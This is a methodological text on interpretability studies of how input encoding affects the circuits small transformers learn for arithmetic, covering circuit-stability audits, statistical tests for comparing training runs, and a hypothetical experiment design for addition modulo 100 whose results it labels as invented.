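The quotient depends on all three inputs, so passing it on should have changed the answer in every row. The answer positions evidently read only which digit the question asks for, and nothing about N or B. A probe can therefore read quantities with an R² of 0.96 even when those quantities are not part of what a later position receives.

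This result held for all three seeds and is strong evidence about one route through the network. In a separate search for a small circuit, N, B and D also reached the answer positions by mostly separate paths. The study did not determine how those positions combine the three inputs, so the network may still compute a quotient there.

The success rates of swaps are hard to compare across encodings. In a single-token network for modular addition, copying the donor's complete final state at the equals sign always produces the donor's answer, whatever algorithm the network learned. Experimenters should therefore swap a similar number of dimensions in each arm and compare the result with swaps of random directions. The hypothesised variable may also differ between arms, such as a carry in one and an angle in the other. A low success rate may then reflect a wrong guess about the variable rather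 than a messy mechanism.

### Circuit size at fixed faithfulness

To measure circuits, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, treat a network as a set E of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. A circuit C is a subset of E. To test it, they let its connections carry their normal activations, while all other connections carry activations from a corrupted version of the question. They use four measures:

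- Faithfulness is the average KL divergence between the answer probabilities of the full network and those of the circuit. KL divergence measures how far two distributions differ, so 0 is perfect.
- Sufficiency is the circuit's accuracy.
- Necessity is the accuracy that remains when the circuit's connections carry the corrupted activations instead. A necessary circuit leaves it close to zero.
- Minimality is |C|/|E|, the share of connections in the circuit.

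Circuit size is meaningful only at a fixed level of one of the first two measures. Darade and Thorat's search kept about 20% of candidate connections, and the resulting circuits had 93.4% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the full networks. These circuits pass if the criterion is 90% of the original accuracy, but at 95% the search has to add connections, which makes the mechanism look less clean.

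Input length affects both the number of connections a circuit uses and their share of the possible connections. In the encodings of addition modulo 113 compared earlier, a head has 6 possible connections between positions with single tokens and 231 with binary digits. If the single-token circuit uses 3 of the 6 and the binary circuit uses 42 of the 231, the single-token circuit is smaller by count, but the binary circuit is smaller by share (18% instead of 50%). Bayat Makou and colleagues merge connections across positions, which would make the number of possible connections equal for both encodings. But merging would hide cases in which a head has different functions for the units digit and the tens digit.

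A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections are kept during evaluation. Some studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. The arms can be compared fairly only if they all use the same rule, preferably the stricter one.

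They also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of them. This test is easy to pass, since random connections rarely form a complete path from question to answer. Xu uses a stricter control, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one small language model, removing four selected heads from the first layer cut accuracy on a retrieval task from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from that layer had no effect. The model learned the task with all six random seeds, using different heads each time.

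### Program length at a fixed match

Program length is the number of lines in the shortest known program that agrees with the network on at least a fraction f of questions. It measures how briefly a person can describe what the network does. The length depends on f. For example, the faulty addition program described earlier, which misses long chains of carries, meets the threshold at f = 90% but not at f = 99%.

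As with RASP, the language's operations can favour one encoding. Dividing the length of a decompiled program by the length of a hand-written reference program for the same encoding removes some of this advantage. The lowest-first addition program shown earlier has six lines and the highest-first one has five. If the decompiled networks needed 12 and 10 lines respectively, both would be twice as long as their references, so neither would be cleaner by this measure.

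### How stable circuits are within one network

Circuit size is a useful measure only if repeating the search on the same network gives a similar circuit. Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 10 connections each and share 6, their index is 6/14, or about 0.43.

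Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this stability in three language models on up to three tasks. They computed the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for individual questions. Across questions, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, a faster approximation that many circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

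They then resampled the questions 100 times and repeated the search each time. The average Jaccard index was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. On one task, two versions of the search in the same model returned circuits with an index of only 0.09. However, some of the circuits reproduced the model poorly. In one of the Llama models, the circuits for another task had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of questions. There is little reason to expect such circuits to match each other, so circuits may be more stable when faithfulness is held fixed at a high level.

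Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to keep only the stable parts:

1. Delete each question from the dataset with probability p and run the circuit search on the rest.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its frequency is above a threshold τ, exclude it if its frequency is below 1 − τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

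There is then a statistical guarantee that every decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of questions. Here r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5, but each search uses only about a tenth of the questions. Since τ is below 1, r can reach 1 only if p is above one half. The method therefore needs a search that works on small samples.

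Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits in GPT-2 small had up to 80% fewer connections at the same or higher accuracy. The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the search settings, and a stable circuit can still be a wrong explanation.

Small arithmetic tasks can avoid sampling error. Addition modulo 113, for example, has only 12,769 input pairs, so a search can use all of them. Researchers still have to choose the search settings.

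### One mechanism or several?

If repeated searches return different circuits, the network may have several mechanisms, or the circuits may be different descriptions of the same mechanism. The findings of two recent audits seem to conflict on this point.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and the same five words again, and then has to produce the target. They extracted 75 circuits, using words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index, which measures overlap, was 0.39 between circuits from the same band and 0.37 between circuits from different bands.

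They then tested whether connections found in only one band do something specific to that band. Starting from the connections common to all bands, they added one band's own connections and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other bands divided by the rise on the band itself, so a value of 1 means the added connections help the other bands as much as their own. Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The connections shared by most bands also recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits implement one computation. As a check, they trained small transformers to switch between two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

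Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same network. Mahale tested GPT-2 small on one task, completing sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. The study combined the options for seven analysis choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the evaluation metric, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers contribute most and how many components take part.

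Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim was that many components in the early layers perform the task (41%), followed by the claim that a few components in the late layers do (28%). Half of all pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less.

Circuit size accounts for much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs still disagreed, against 38% for random circuits. Before this adjustment, real circuits had looked less consistent than random ones, because large random circuits touch every component and so always lead to the same claim. Comparing circuits of different sizes can cause the same mistake in an encoding study.

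Mahale also argues that these circuits do not share one mechanism, because they don't get the same questions right. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A third of the circuits had just ten of the network's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits with 95% accuracy, meanwhile, make few errors, and the ablation may cause different errors in circuits that share a mechanism.

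The two audits therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one main search method, and their circuits in all but the smallest model kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that barely work. Circuits found by one good method may be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not. A direct test would be to measure whether connections from one of Mahale's accurate circuits improve another, as in the transfer test.

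In both audits, even circuits from the same trained network had low overlap, so low overlap is poor evidence of different algorithms. Modest differences in size are poor evidence too. In the largest model in the copying study, circuits for the rarest words in the main comparison had 28% more connections than circuits for the most common words, although the mechanism seemed to be the same. Token frequency also differs between encodings, because each digit token appears far more often in training than each whole-number token. If the single-token circuit is a quarter larger, the difference may only reflect token frequency.

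### Matching accuracy and baselines

A network that gets 85% of questions right may have a messy mechanism because it hasn't finished learning. Experimenters should therefore compare cleanness among runs that reach the same accuracy on complete answers, say 99.9%, and check that their losses are similar. They should also report how many runs in each arm reached that accuracy, since the comparison leaves out the rest.

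Each arm also needs its own baseline, which could be an untrained network, a random circuit of the same size or a swap of random directions. A simple normalised score is

(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

Suppose a parity probe reaches 0.95 in both arms, with a baseline of 0.90 for binary digits and 0.10 for single tokens. The normalised scores are 0.50 and 0.94. If the baseline is already perfect, the score is undefined and we can't use the probe to measure the effect of training in that arm.

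It seems better to choose one main measure in advance than to combine all five into one index, which would hide conflicts between them and require arbitrary weights. The success rate of swaps is probably the best choice, because it tests whether the network uses the variable. The other four can then show whether the result depends on how cleanness is defined.

### Blind analysts and written criteria

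People still decide which variables to test and whether an explanation is convincing. A researcher who expects digits to give a cleaner mechanism may search longer in the digit networks, or accept a rougher explanation there. Blinding analysts to which arm a network comes from reduces this risk.

Blinding an analyst to the encoding is difficult because the attention patterns reveal it: a pattern with 21 positions can't come from a three-token input. Instead, one analyst can study the network and write the algorithm it seems to use as a program, along with predictions for a set of swaps. A second person, or a script, then scores the predictions without seeing the encoding. The first analyst can at least be blind to whether a network is trained and whether it belongs to the original arm or a relabelling control. If analysts also find tidy algorithms in untrained networks, their judgements are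 unreliable.

At least two analysts should classify each network independently. If they agree on 16 of 20 networks and each labels half of them "carry" and half "other", they would be expected to agree on half by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Every network should get the same amount of analysis time, because an analyst can usually improve an explanation by working on it longer.

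Experimenters should write down these criteria, along with the level of description, before the main runs. Mahale's study is a good model for this. Mahale fixed the thresholds in advance, published the program that turns circuits into claims, drafted one abstract for each possible outcome, and logged every later change, noting whether it came before or after the affected result. For an encoding study, the written plan should specify the main measure, the required accuracy, the search settings and the rule for labelling a network "unexplained".

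## Statistics for comparing encodings

The encoding effect is a difference between two distributions of training runs, so the evidence for it depends on how many networks researchers train. Test questions, attention heads and probe folds (subsets of the data used in turn to fit and check a probe) are repeated measurements of a single network. Researchers can use them to estimate how precisely they have measured that network, but not what another seed would have produced.

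Suppose an experimenter trains one network per encoding and performs 400 variable swaps on each. The swaps succeed 90% of the time in the digit network and 70% of the time in the single-token network. A test that treats the swaps as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for the difference, so the 20-point gap looks highly significant. But if success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, two networks with the *same* encoding will differ by 20 points or more about a third of the time, even if the experimenter performs more swaps.

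Measuring one network at several checkpoints is also a poor substitute for training more networks, because it doesn't capture the variation between seeds. In the experiment by Liao and Liang in which seeds supported opposite conclusions, the standard deviation across the later checkpoints of a single run was typically 0.07 and at most 0.30, while different seeds were up to 0.88 apart.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) splits the variance of a run's score into σ² + v, where σ² is the variance between runs and v is the variance added by testing each run on a limited sample. A larger test sample reduces v but not σ². Testing every possible question, as small arithmetic tasks allow, removes v from the accuracy score.

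### A model of the variation

A simple model writes the outcome of one run, such as its swap success rate, as a sum:

outcome = average + E + A + H + E×A + E×H + S + M

| Term | Source of variation | Meaning for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| E | Encoding | The effect the experiment tries to estimate |
| A, H | Architecture, hyperparameters | Cancel out if every encoding uses the same ones |
| E×A, E×H | Encoding effects that differ between architectures or settings | If large, the claim holds only for the conditions tested |
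| S | Seed | Only more runs reduce its influence |
| M | Measurement error | More questions or repeated analyses of the same network reduce it |

Measurement error can be large when the outcome is a circuit, as Méloux and colleagues found by repeating circuit searches on the same network.

The interaction terms are easy to overlook. Suppose an experimenter trains two encodings at k hyperparameter settings, with n seeds per setting and m measurements per run. The variance of the estimated encoding effect is

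2 × (σ²_EH/k + σ²_S/(kn) + σ²_M/(knm)).

More seeds shrink the parts due to seeds and measurement error, but only more settings shrink the part due to the interaction. The table uses standard deviations of 0.10 for the interaction, 0.10 for seeds and 0.05 for measurement error, with one measurement per run. Each design has 24 runs per encoding.

| Settings × seeds | Standard error of the encoding effect |
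|---|---|
| 1 × 24 | 0.145 |
| 6 × 4 | 0.066 |
| 24 × 1 | 0.043 |

For claims about a whole range of settings, the design with one setting understates the error. Its runs vary only because of seeds and measurement, so the experimenter would calculate a standard error of 0.032, less than a quarter of the true value. If the claim concerns only that one setting, 0.032 is correct. The last design is the most precise, but it can't separate the interaction from seed variation. Six settings with four seeds each is probably a better compromise.

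The same problem affects machine-learning benchmarks. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs for most sources. The choice of training data caused the most variation, and initial weights usually caused less than half as much. They then compared tuning the hyperparameters once with tuning them again for every run. When only the initial weights varied, 100 runs that shared one tuning gave an estimate at most about as precise as two separately tuned runs. When the data, the order and all other random choices varied too, those 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 separately tuned runs, depending on the task. The experiment took 21 hours with one tuning and 1,070 hours with separate tuning.

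Their tasks involved images, text and proteins, so the exact proportions may not hold for arithmetic. Still, varying only the initial weights in an encoding study will probably lead to understated uncertainty.

### Exact tests with few runs

A permutation test measures how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Suppose three runs with digit encoding score 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88, and three with single-token encoding score 0.79, 0.74 and 0.70. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two labelled groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference this large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and a larger difference would not lower it.

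| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

A t-test can give much smaller p-values than a permutation test with the same number of runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares four language-model variants with three seeds each. For one pair, a one-sided Welch's t-test (which allows unequal variances) gave p = 0.00044, while a one-sided permutation test could not have gone below 0.05. The smaller p-value depends on assuming that the scores are normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. This assumption is reasonable for a language model's loss, but not for an outcome such as whether a run groks.

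*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) uses simulations to compare six tests on several kinds of distribution. Colas et al. found Welch's t-test the most robust, and suggest a significance threshold such as 0.01 when the scores may not be normally distributed. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, gave false positives more than 10% of the time when two bimodal distributions had the same centre but different spreads.

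They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm, but the problem seems to be how they implemented the test. In one simulation with two runs per arm, their permutation test found a significant difference 30% of the time. An exact test could never find one with so few runs, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.33. Their version probably didn't count divisions of the runs that tie with the observed one. An exact permutation test that counts ties keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of runs, provided that the two arms have identical distributions when there is no effect, which is true here by the definition of no encoding effect.

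If runs are matched, for example by sharing a train/test split, the test can swap labels only within pairs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend matching because it removes shared variation from the comparison. However, five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.06, compared with 0.008 for unmatched runs. With six pairs, it is 0.03.

### Counting how often a mechanism appears

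When the outcome is a category, such as "learned rotation", Fisher's exact test applies the same logic to counts. If 9 of 10 digit runs learn rotation but only 5 of 10 single-token runs do, the two-sided p-value is 0.14, despite the difference of 40 percentage points. The table repeats the test with the same observed shares and more runs. The last column gives the test's power, which is the chance of a p-value below 0.05 if the true rates are 90% and 50%.

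| Runs per arm | Observed counts | p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 5 | 0.14 | 30% |
| 20 | 18 and 10 | 0.014 | 74% |
| 30 | 27 and 15 | 0.0015 | 91% |

With ten runs per arm, an experimenter would miss this large effect about seven times in ten.

Ten runs are also far too few to show that networks with a given encoding never learn a particular algorithm, such as the pizza algorithm. If an algorithm occurs in a fraction r of runs, the chance of never seeing it in ten runs is (1 − r)¹⁰. This falls to 5% at r = 0.26, so zero occurrences in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Thirty runs lower this bound to about 10%, and it takes 59 runs to bring it below 5%.

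### Bimodal outcomes

A mean describes typical runs only if most runs are near it. Suppose that with encoding A, six of ten networks generalise perfectly and four stay at chance, while with encoding B, all ten reach 60%. Both means are about 60%, but no network with encoding A scores near 60%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such distributions by training small transformers from hundreds of seeds. One task was lowest-first addition with index hints, using up to 35 digits in training and 40 in testing. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that generalised to the longer numbers and one that didn't. All-or-nothing scoring of answers might have created the clusters, but they remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of each answer.

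For each size, they therefore reported the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs. Both mostly rose gradually as networks grew, while the most common accuracy jumped suddenly. In a counting task, the mean accuracy of all runs fell over some ranges of size, even though the mean accuracy of the successful runs did not. An encoding could likewise change how often networks succeed, how well the successful ones do, or both.

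Chance can also affect when a network learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models of five sizes, with ten initialisations each, and found that sudden improvements occur when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. A run stopped at step 50,000 before generalising might therefore have succeeded by step 60,000, so we know only that its time to generalise exceeds 50,000 steps. Leaving such runs out, or recording their time as 50,000, makes a slow encoding look faster than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a study ends, handles these incomplete times correctly.

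With ten or twenty runs per condition, the best summary is a plot with one dot per run. Zhao and colleagues used a formal test for two peaks in an experiment with 80 runs per condition, but such tests have little power with only ten.

### Failed runs

Many studies analyse only networks that reach high accuracy, because a network that never learned to add has no addition algorithm to describe. Leaving out the failed runs can create an apparent encoding effect or hide a real one, as in these two hypothetical experiments with 40 runs per encoding:

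| | Rotation | Carries | Failed | Rotation among all runs | Rotation among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, encoding A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Experiment 1, encoding B | 20 | 5 | 15 | 50% | 80% |
| Experiment 2, encoding A | 24 | 8 | 8 | 60% | 75% |
| Experiment 2, encoding B | 12 | 4 | 24 | 30% | 75% |

In the first experiment, the same number of runs learn rotation under both encodings. Encoding B mainly makes runs with carries rarer, which makes it seem to favour rotation if we look only at successful runs. In the second experiment, encoding B halves the number of runs that learn rotation, but we see no difference between the encodings if we look only at successful runs.

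Whether a network counts as successful also depends on the training budget and settings. Liao and Liang dropped five versions of their language that stated the old value only twice, because in four of them the network didn't learn to look up values within the available training steps. They also found that halving the starting value of one attention parameter kept the network from learning on the slowest remaining version. Their finding that all 75 networks reached 99.9% accuracy therefore applies to a selected set of conditions.

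The simplest remedy is to treat "failed" as one of the possible outcomes, defined by an accuracy threshold and a training length that the experimenter fixes in advance. The experimenter can also bound what the failed runs might have learned. In the first experiment, if all 15 failed B-runs had eventually succeeded, the share of B-runs with rotation could have been anything from 50% to 88%. An experimenter can safely repeat a run that stopped because of a power cut, but a run whose loss diverged counts as a failure, since the encoding may have caused the divergence.

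### The best of several runs

Reporting only the best run creates a different bias, which favors encodings with more runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six is 1.27 above. An encoding with six runs will appear on average 0.42 standard deviations better than one with three runs and the same score distribution. This is a concern for Charton's GCD results, which are the best of three or six runs per base.

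Comparing the best run from each encoding favors the more variable encoding, even when both have the same number of runs. Suppose both encodings average 80%, with standard deviations of 2 and 8 points. The best of six runs has an expected score of 82.5% for the first and 90.1% for the second. Choosing the best few checkpoints, as Baeumel and colleagues did for their probes, has a similar effect. Scoring the chosen networks on new questions corrects for luck in their scores but not in their training, so the experimenter still has to report all runs.

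### Confidence intervals and mixed models

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For an encoding effect, the procedure is:

1. Draw ten runs at random, with replacement, from the ten A-runs, and do the same for the B-runs. Each run keeps all its measurements.
2. Calculate the difference between the two groups.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

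Resampling only the test questions leaves out the variation between seeds. Resampling runs includes that variation but works poorly when there are few runs. In Colas and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap tests gave far too many false positives unless there were more than about 40 runs per arm, and they advise against using these tests with fewer than 50. For example, if all ten runs in an arm succeed, every resample also consists of ten successes, so the bootstrap interval for the success rate is 100% to 100%. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as low as 74%. Exact intervals are therefore the better choice for success rates estimated from ten to thirty runs.

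A mixed model estimates the terms of the variance model together. It treats the encoding as a fixed effect, which the researcher wants to estimate, and settings, splits and runs as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations. If an experimenter performs 400 swaps on each of 20 networks, the model needs a term for the run, or it will treat the data as 8,000 independent observations. Two or three architectures are too few to estimate a variance, so it is better to estimate the encoding effect separately for each. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually fit a logistic version of the model. If every run in one arm succeeds, the logistic model's estimate of the effect grows without limit, but Fisher's test still works.

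### Many encodings and many metrics

Six encodings form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on five metrics takes 75 tests. If no encoding had any effect, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce 3.75 false positives on average.

Colas et al. and Bouthillier et al. both discuss the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. With 75 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/75 = 0.00067. A permutation test with five runs per arm can't produce a p-value below 0.008, so no result could be significant, however large the effect. Getting below the threshold takes at least seven runs per arm.

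Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/75, the next with 0.05/74, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Running fewer tests is the most effective solution. An experimenter who chooses one main metric and compares five encodings with a single reference has five tests and a threshold of 0.01. The other metrics can still appear in the results, labelled as secondary.

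### Evidence that an encoding makes no difference

A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that two encodings have the same effect. Suppose 8 of 10 runs with encoding A and 7 of 10 runs with encoding B learn rotation. Fisher's test gives p = 1, but a 90% interval for the difference runs from about −21 to +39 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

To support a claim of no difference, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out differences above the margin and one to rule out differences below its negative. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the negative of the margin and the margin. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval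 too, so that readers can apply a different margin.

Equivalence tests need many runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an earlier study by Knopov that ran two training methods twice each and compared their AUROC, a score for how well a network separates two classes. The scores differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test could not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). Given the noise in those runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of establishing it. Even if the two methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method.

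Categorical outcomes require even more runs. If 80% of runs learn rotation under both encodings, an equivalence test needs about 69 runs per encoding to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. A 10-point margin requires about 274 runs per encoding. Showing that the encoding doesn't change the algorithm may therefore take more runs than showing that it does.

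### Choosing the number of runs

For a numerical outcome, the number of runs per arm needed to detect a true difference Δ is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs with the same encoding. For a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n is about 15.7σ²/Δ². *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. The guide warns against using the spread between test questions or between training steps as σ, because neither shows how much the seed matters.

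Colas and colleagues give similar figures for effects measured in standard deviations: about 100 runs per arm for an effect of 0.5, 20 for an effect of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect of 2. The formula suggests about 63 runs would be enough for an effect of 0.5, but their simulations went from 50 runs, which gave 69% power, straight to 100, which gave 94%.

Bouthillier and colleagues consider P(A > B), the probability that a random run of A beats a random run of B. They suggest a difference is meaningful if this probability is at least 0.75, which takes 29 runs to detect with 95% power. This threshold is too strict when each run either succeeds or fails. If we count ties as half, P(A > B) equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the success rates, so rates of 90% and 50% give only 0.70.

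The value of σ usually has to come from a pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds, but ten runs give a poor estimate of the variance. If the noise is normal, the upper 95% bound on the variance is 2.7 times the estimate, and using the bound multiplies the required number of runs by the same factor. Knopov and Shvai found that using an upper bound instead of the estimate made experiments much less likely to be too small. An experimenter who can't do that many runs could use a less cautious bound, such as 80%.

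Measuring each run more precisely can reduce the number of runs needed, but only up to a point. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares reinforcement-learning agents using 30 matched seeds, separates the variance between seeds from evaluation noise that repeated measurement can reduce. For matched runs, the formula becomes n = 7.85V/Δ², where V is the variance of the difference within a pair. Suppose seeds contribute 0.01 to V and measurement noise contributes 0.01/m, where m is the number of measurements per run. Detecting a difference of 0.10 then takes 16 pairs with one measurement per run, 9 with ten, and at least 8 with any number.

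### Exploratory and confirmatory runs

Researchers often don't know in advance which algorithms their networks will learn, so they need some runs to explore. They can't fairly test a hypothesis on the same runs they used to form it. Suppose a researcher looks at ten runs per encoding, defines eight categories of algorithm, and notices that one category is much more common under encoding A. A p-value for that category from the same runs is too small, because the researcher chose the category for its large difference between encodings.

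Training new networks solves this problem. For example, an experimenter could develop the probes, categories and thresholds on networks trained with seeds 1 to 10, write down the analysis, and then run it once on networks trained with seeds 101 to 130. The report should include the exploratory runs, but the final test should use only the new networks. Training the extra networks takes little compute when they are small, and researchers can explore as freely as they like in the first stage.

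Experimenters must also fix the number of confirmatory runs in advance. An experimenter who tests the results five times as runs accumulate, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has a false-positive rate of about 14%. Sequential methods allow early stopping by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

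## A worked design with addition modulo 100

The following experiment illustrates how the controls and statistics discussed so far fit together. Nobody has run it, and all the results below are invented.

This experiment tests whether the arithmetic structure of decimal digits changes how a small transformer adds. The task is addition modulo 100, which keeps the last two digits of a sum, so 37 + 85 gives 22. Each two-digit string, from 00 to 99, represents exactly one of the numbers 0 to 99. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders on division by 4 and 25 also identify it. There are only 10,000 input pairs, so an experimenter can test them all.

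The answer is always a single token, so that the effects of the output encoding don't mix with those of the input encoding. Baeumel and colleagues varied the output encoding and found large effects on training.

### Five encodings of one question

| Arm | Input for 37 + 85 | Answer | Symbols in first / second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | `37` `_` `85` `_` `=` | `22` | 100 / 1 |
| Relabelled | `61` `_` `14` `_` `=` | `70` | 100 / 1 |
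| Digits | `3` `7` `8` `5` `=` | `22` | 10 / 10 |
| Remainders | `1` `12` `1` `10` `=` | `22` | 4 / 25 |
| Random code | `9` `0` `2` `6` `=` | `22` | 10 / 10 |

In the remainder arm, 37 becomes (1, 12), its remainders on division by 4 and 25, and 85 becomes (1, 10). Adding the pairs entry by entry gives (2, 22), which are the remainders of 22, the sum of 37 and 85 modulo 100.

The filler `_` gives the single-token arms the same five positions as the others. The two places use separate sets of tokens, so the 3 in 37 is a different token from the 3 in 73. Otherwise, a remainder of 1 on division by 4 and a remainder of 1 on division by 25 would share a vector. Each run of the relabelled and random-code arms uses a new renaming or shuffle, so the results don't depend on one particular code.

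The arms still differ in their number of input weights. At a width of 128, the single-token arm has about 10,400 more than the digit arm. This is 2.5% of the weights in a two-layer network, which seems small enough to accept.

### What each contrast isolates

- Digits against random code isolates arithmetic structure. Both use two symbols per number, and every symbol appears in ten numbers, but only the digits are related to the sum. This is the main contrast.
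- Random code against single tokens isolates splitting. Neither input contains arithmetic information, but a random-code network has to combine two tokens to know which number it has read.
- Digits against remainders isolates the carry, though not perfectly. Both split a number into meaningful parts, but the remainder arm has 4 and 25 symbols instead of 10 and 10. Each remainder on division by 25 occurs in only four numbers, so the network gets less practice with it.
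- Single tokens against relabelled tokens measures noise, because renaming tokens can't change the distribution of learned algorithms.

A network that adds decimal digits column by column has to carry, and renaming the digits can't remove the carry. If the columns were independent, adding ten copies of any number would give zero, but ten 1s make 10.

But the carry can take other forms. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) shows that two-digit addition in base b has b^(b−2) equivalent carry tables, or 100 million in base 10. Four of these each use a single nonzero carry value (1, 3, 7 or 9). If the digits are encoded as unrelated symbols, these four tables give the same learning problem with the digits in a different order.

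Most of the other tables are more complicated, and an extra arm that uses one of them would be useful. The experimenter could shift each tens digit by an amount that depends on the units digit, for example by 4 when the units digit is 7, 1 when it is 5 and 8 when it is 2. Then 37 becomes (7, 7), 85 becomes (9, 5) and 22 becomes (0, 2). The units digits still add as usual, but 7 + 5 now carries 4, and other pairs carry other values.

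If networks do better with digits than with the random code, this arm would help show whether the separate units column is enough or whether the simple carry matters too. Dawes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks with every possible table in bases 3 to 5, with ten initialisations each, and the networks learned complicated tables less well. Their networks received the digits one column at a time, which is easier than reading whole numbers, so a transformer might behave differently.

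### Predictions before training

| Arm | Is a carry needed? | Does the input split the task into two independent sums? | Predicted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token and relabelled | No | No | Rotate whole numbers |
| Digits | Yes, when adding by columns | No, the tens depend on the units | Add columns and carry |
| Remainders | No | Yes | Add modulo 4 and modulo 25 |
| Random code | No | No | Identify each number, then rotate, or fail to generalise |

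The prediction for digits could easily be wrong, because a network can add digits by rotation without computing a carry. On a circle with 100 positions, each unit is 3.6° and each ten is 36°, so 37 is at 3 × 36° + 7 × 3.6° = 133.2° and 85 is at 306°. The two angles sum to 439.2°, which is the same direction as 79.2°, the position of 22. The experiment tests whether networks given digits add by rotation or column by column.

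The single-token prediction is also uncertain, because 100 is composite and Nanda and colleagues used only prime moduli. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* trained 5,000 networks on addition modulo 66 and found a preference for waves that track an exact remainder, such as the remainder modulo 6. However, networks often learned only one such wave alongside others that track no exact remainder. Single-token networks for modulo 100 will therefore probably not split the task completely into sums modulo 4 and 25, though some might. A rough formula in the same paper suggests that they will use about ln 100 ≈ 5 waves.

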